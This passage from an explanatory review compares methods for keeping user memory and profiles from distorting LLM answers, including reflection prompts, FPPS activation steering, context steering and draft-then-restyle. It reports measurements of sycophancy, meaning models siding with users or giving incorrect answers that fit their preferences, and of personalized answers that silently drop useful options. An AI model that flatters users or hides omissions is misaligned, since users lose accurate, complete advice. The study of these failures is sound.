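A remedy that needs fewer resources is to have the model consider whether it needs the personal data before it answers. Wang and colleagues tested this reflection step on five models given both a user profile and retrieved memories. Each cell below gives the score before and after adding the step, with the score without user data in brackets. Higher scores are better in every column.

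| Model | Avoids irrelevant references | Useful-item recall | Resists taking the user's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 → 100.0 (100) | 39.1 → 45.4 (86.5) | 20.3 → 48.0 (99.5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 91.0 (100) | 30.6 → 38.9 (83.0) | 0.4 → 42.5 (52.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7 → 96.5 (100) | 36.6 → 42.1 (84.1) | 24.1 → 56.0 (99.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 → 85.5 (100) | 46.9 → 53.1 (77.8) | 14.9 → 34.0 (99.8) |
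| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 (99.4) | 22.1 → 36.3 (71.3) | 0.4 → 21.0 (55.1) |

Reflection removed at least three-quarters of the problem with irrelevant references in every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it restored only 12–29% of the lost recall. The results for stance were in between, with reflection recovering from about a fifth of the loss in Gemini 2.5 Flash to about four-fifths in Claude Haiku 4.5.

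Wang and colleagues infer that personal data changes which answers a model would consider, so removing explicit mentions of the user doesn't undo that change. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the reflection step has the model judge whether personal data is necessary. The data is clearly unnecessary for a mathematics problem, so the model ignores the profile, but it can reasonably be judged necessary for a question about side income, so the model keeps using the profile and leaves out the same options as before. A better prompt for advice would have the model list what it would suggest to anyone and then justify each item it drops. If recall stayed low even with that prompt, Wang and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing.

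Part of the remaining gap may also be harmless, because the test's broad definition of "useful" penalizes short, well-chosen lists.

A developer cannot judge the range of options in an answer by checking whether it mentions the user. An answer that begins "since you lost money on shares" at least shows why a share fund is missing. If a reflection step removes that phrase but doesn't restore the fund, the user is less likely to notice the omission.

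### Correcting the model from the inside

Developers with access to a model's internal calculations can change them directly. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied what they call personalization-induced hallucination, in which a model answers a factual question correctly without user data but incorrectly with it. They argue that the model's internal patterns for a user's preferences overlap with those for facts, so adding preferences also alters how the model represents facts.

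Their method, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), begins by finding where in the model this happens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. At each layer, the researchers measure perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. They then compare its value with and without the user's history:

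deviation = |perplexity with history − perplexity without history| ÷ perplexity with history

If perplexity is 10 with the history and 4 without it, the deviation is (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6. FPPS works on the layer where the deviation is most consistently large.

A simple classifier then reads that layer's numbers and estimates p, the probability that user data is distorting a fact. The researchers train it on cases where the history spoiled a correct answer and cases where the history made a correct answer possible. FPPS uses p in one of three ways:

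- **Hard correction** restores the numbers the layer would have had without user data whenever p exceeds a threshold.
- **Soft correction** adds γ × (p − 0.5) × s to the layer's numbers. Here s is the average difference between the model's internal state on factual questions and on personal ones, and γ sets the strength. The correction pushes toward the factual pattern when p is above 0.5 and toward the personal one when it is below.
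- **Mixed correction** uses the soft version below the threshold and the hard version above it.

The test set had 1,000 questions, half about general facts and half requiring the user's history. The table shows the percentage that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with a method that adds a profile to the prompt.

| Correction | Personal questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 17.2 |
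| Hard | 37.6 | 80.8 |
| Soft | 48.4 | 20.8 |
| Mixed | 46.4 | 75.2 |

The mixed version recovers most of the factual accuracy while performing only slightly worse on the personal questions. It had the best average across the two kinds of question for all three models and all four personalization methods that Sun and colleagues tested. Starting scores on factual questions were only 9% to 40%, which suggests that the histories were unusually misleading, so gains in everyday use would probably be smaller.

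Most of the improvement seems to come from switching personalization off. The soft version, which adjusts the balance between facts and preferences, raised factual accuracy by less than 6 points in 11 of the 12 combinations. FPPS is therefore mainly a way to decide when to use memory. This suits a test in which each question is either personal or factual. The savings question is both, since a good answer needs the user's age and employment as well as an undistorted list of options. A single switch cannot let in those details while preventing personal data from distorting the list.

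Sun and colleagues also simulated how such errors might spread. Small models played students who questioned a larger model until they thought they had learned the answer. Simulated students with a personalized teacher were 10.5% less accurate on average than those with a non-personalized one, and FPPS recovered 7.0%. Real students might check a surprising answer elsewhere, so the simulation is weak evidence about people.

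A related technique, context steering, acts on the model's output instead of its inner layers. At each step the model calculates the probability of every possible next word twice, once with the user's data and once without. The system then scales the difference:

adjusted score = log P(with data) + λ × [log P(with data) − log P(without data)]

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = −1 it ignores the user's data, and positive values exaggerate the data's influence. Suppose the model would put the share fund next in the savings list with probability 0.4 without user data and 0.1 with it. At λ = −0.5 the adjusted value is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, before the system rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

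This would work well as a slider that lets users turn personalization down without turning it off. But λ scales every effect of the data at once, so a user who turned it down to see the share fund again would also lose some of the plain wording they wanted. The developer could scale only the effect of the note about shares, but would first have to sort the notes, which is the hard part.

### Writing the substance before the style

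In the remaining method, the model first answers the question without any user data. A second step then rewrites that answer in the user's preferred style, with instructions to keep every option, fact and warning. This step needs only the user's style preference, so it could receive one of the instructions used in routing instead of the profile.

The nearest evidence comes from the experiments on style and stated preferences. In tests by Okite and colleagues, Llama-70B lost fewer correct answers when it answered first and restyled afterwards. In tests by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, the same method preserved more of each answer's length. These results are encouraging, but they measure multiple-choice accuracy and length, not whether the rewrite keeps a list of options intact. OP-Bench's Self-Critic remedy also works in two steps, but its first draft already uses memory, so it doesn't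 test this method.

The main advantage of writing an unpersonalized draft first is that software can compare it with the final answer and restore anything missing, or add a line such as "I left out two accounts that you can't open". A system that personalizes from the start has no such draft unless it generates one separately.

A draft written without user data will be wrong or unhelpful for some questions. It could not have told OpenAI's underwater photographer which part fits their camera, and it might give a tenant another country's law. Developers could include a short list of facts, such as location, age and equipment, in the first step but leave out opinions, moods and past complaints. This is a looser version of the rule about holding substance fixed, and it is also hard to apply to notes that mix facts and wishes.

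A general draft can also be too narrow, as it is for the saver whose religion forbids earning interest. One solution is to write a second draft using the user's data and merge the two. The system would accept anything the personalized draft adds, such as interest-free accounts, but would have to mention anything that draft leaves out. Answers would take longer and might become cluttered, so this makes more sense for advice about money, work or health than for recipes.

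### How the methods compare

The figures below come from different models and questions, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | Effort saved | Accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style instruction only | Matches style, but the user must repeat relevant facts | TruthfulQA score down 0.105 | Unmeasured; some traits alter it directly |
| Filtering memories | Use of personal facts falls by up to 8.5% | No separate figure | Repetition counts toward a combined score that rises by up to 20.0% |
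| Reflecting first | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | 12–29% of lost recall restored |
| FPPS, mixed version | Personal questions answered almost as well | Factual questions up from 17.2% to 75.2% | Unmeasured |
| Drafting, then restyling | Matches style; facts about the user need a separate route | Lost answers down from 5.6% to about 1% | Length better preserved; options unmeasured |

For a setting meant to change only tone or layout, the best combination looks like drafting first and passing on a style instruction from a carefully checked list. This limits what personal data can change and makes omissions easy to detect. FPPS has the strongest result on accuracy, but only the model's developer or someone using a model with public weights can apply it. Reflection is easy to add and worth using against irrelevant remarks, but not to protect the range of advice.

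None of these results shows that a method can let personal data change only what it should. To test this, researchers would add or reverse one stored note at a time and keep the rest of the profile the same. They would use three kinds of note: a style preference, such as "likes short answers"; a circumstance, such as "self-employed"; and an attitude, such as "hated losing money on shares". Style preferences should change only the wording. Circumstances may change the options, as long as the answer mentions what it leaves out. Attitudes may change the wording but should not remove a useful option or turn a neutral description into a warning.

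Such a test needs thousands of comparisons, so cheap marking would help. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Personalization via Semantic Constraint Verification*, use a small model that checks whether one text logically implies another, and report that it works up to 2,100 times faster than a large judge model. It checks separately whether an answer is correct and whether it fits the user's preference, which gives four results:

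| | Fits the preference | Does not fit the preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Personalization | Generalization |
| **Incorrect** | Sycophancy | Failure |

Used this way, the check could count the savings answer without the share fund as successful personalization, because all five remaining options are real and the answer fits the user's dislike of shares. Researchers could adapt the method by running it once for each useful option, asking whether the answer implies that a share fund is available, then a savings account, and so on. The fraction of options that pass is useful-item recall. Li and colleagues found that the best of their small models stayed over 96% accurate after substantial rewording, which matters for a test that deliberately changes style. People would still need to check a sample for slanted descriptions, because an answer that calls the share fund a gamble also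 implies that it exists.

A method would succeed if adding a user's attitude lowered recall by no more than the chance difference between two unpersonalized answers, and if style preferences and circumstances still helped people decide faster. For example, if two unpersonalized answers typically differ by 0.05 in recall, an average drop of 0.02 after adding the complaint about shares would pass and a drop of 0.20 would fail. The second condition is necessary because a system that ignored all personal data would pass the first without saving anyone effort.
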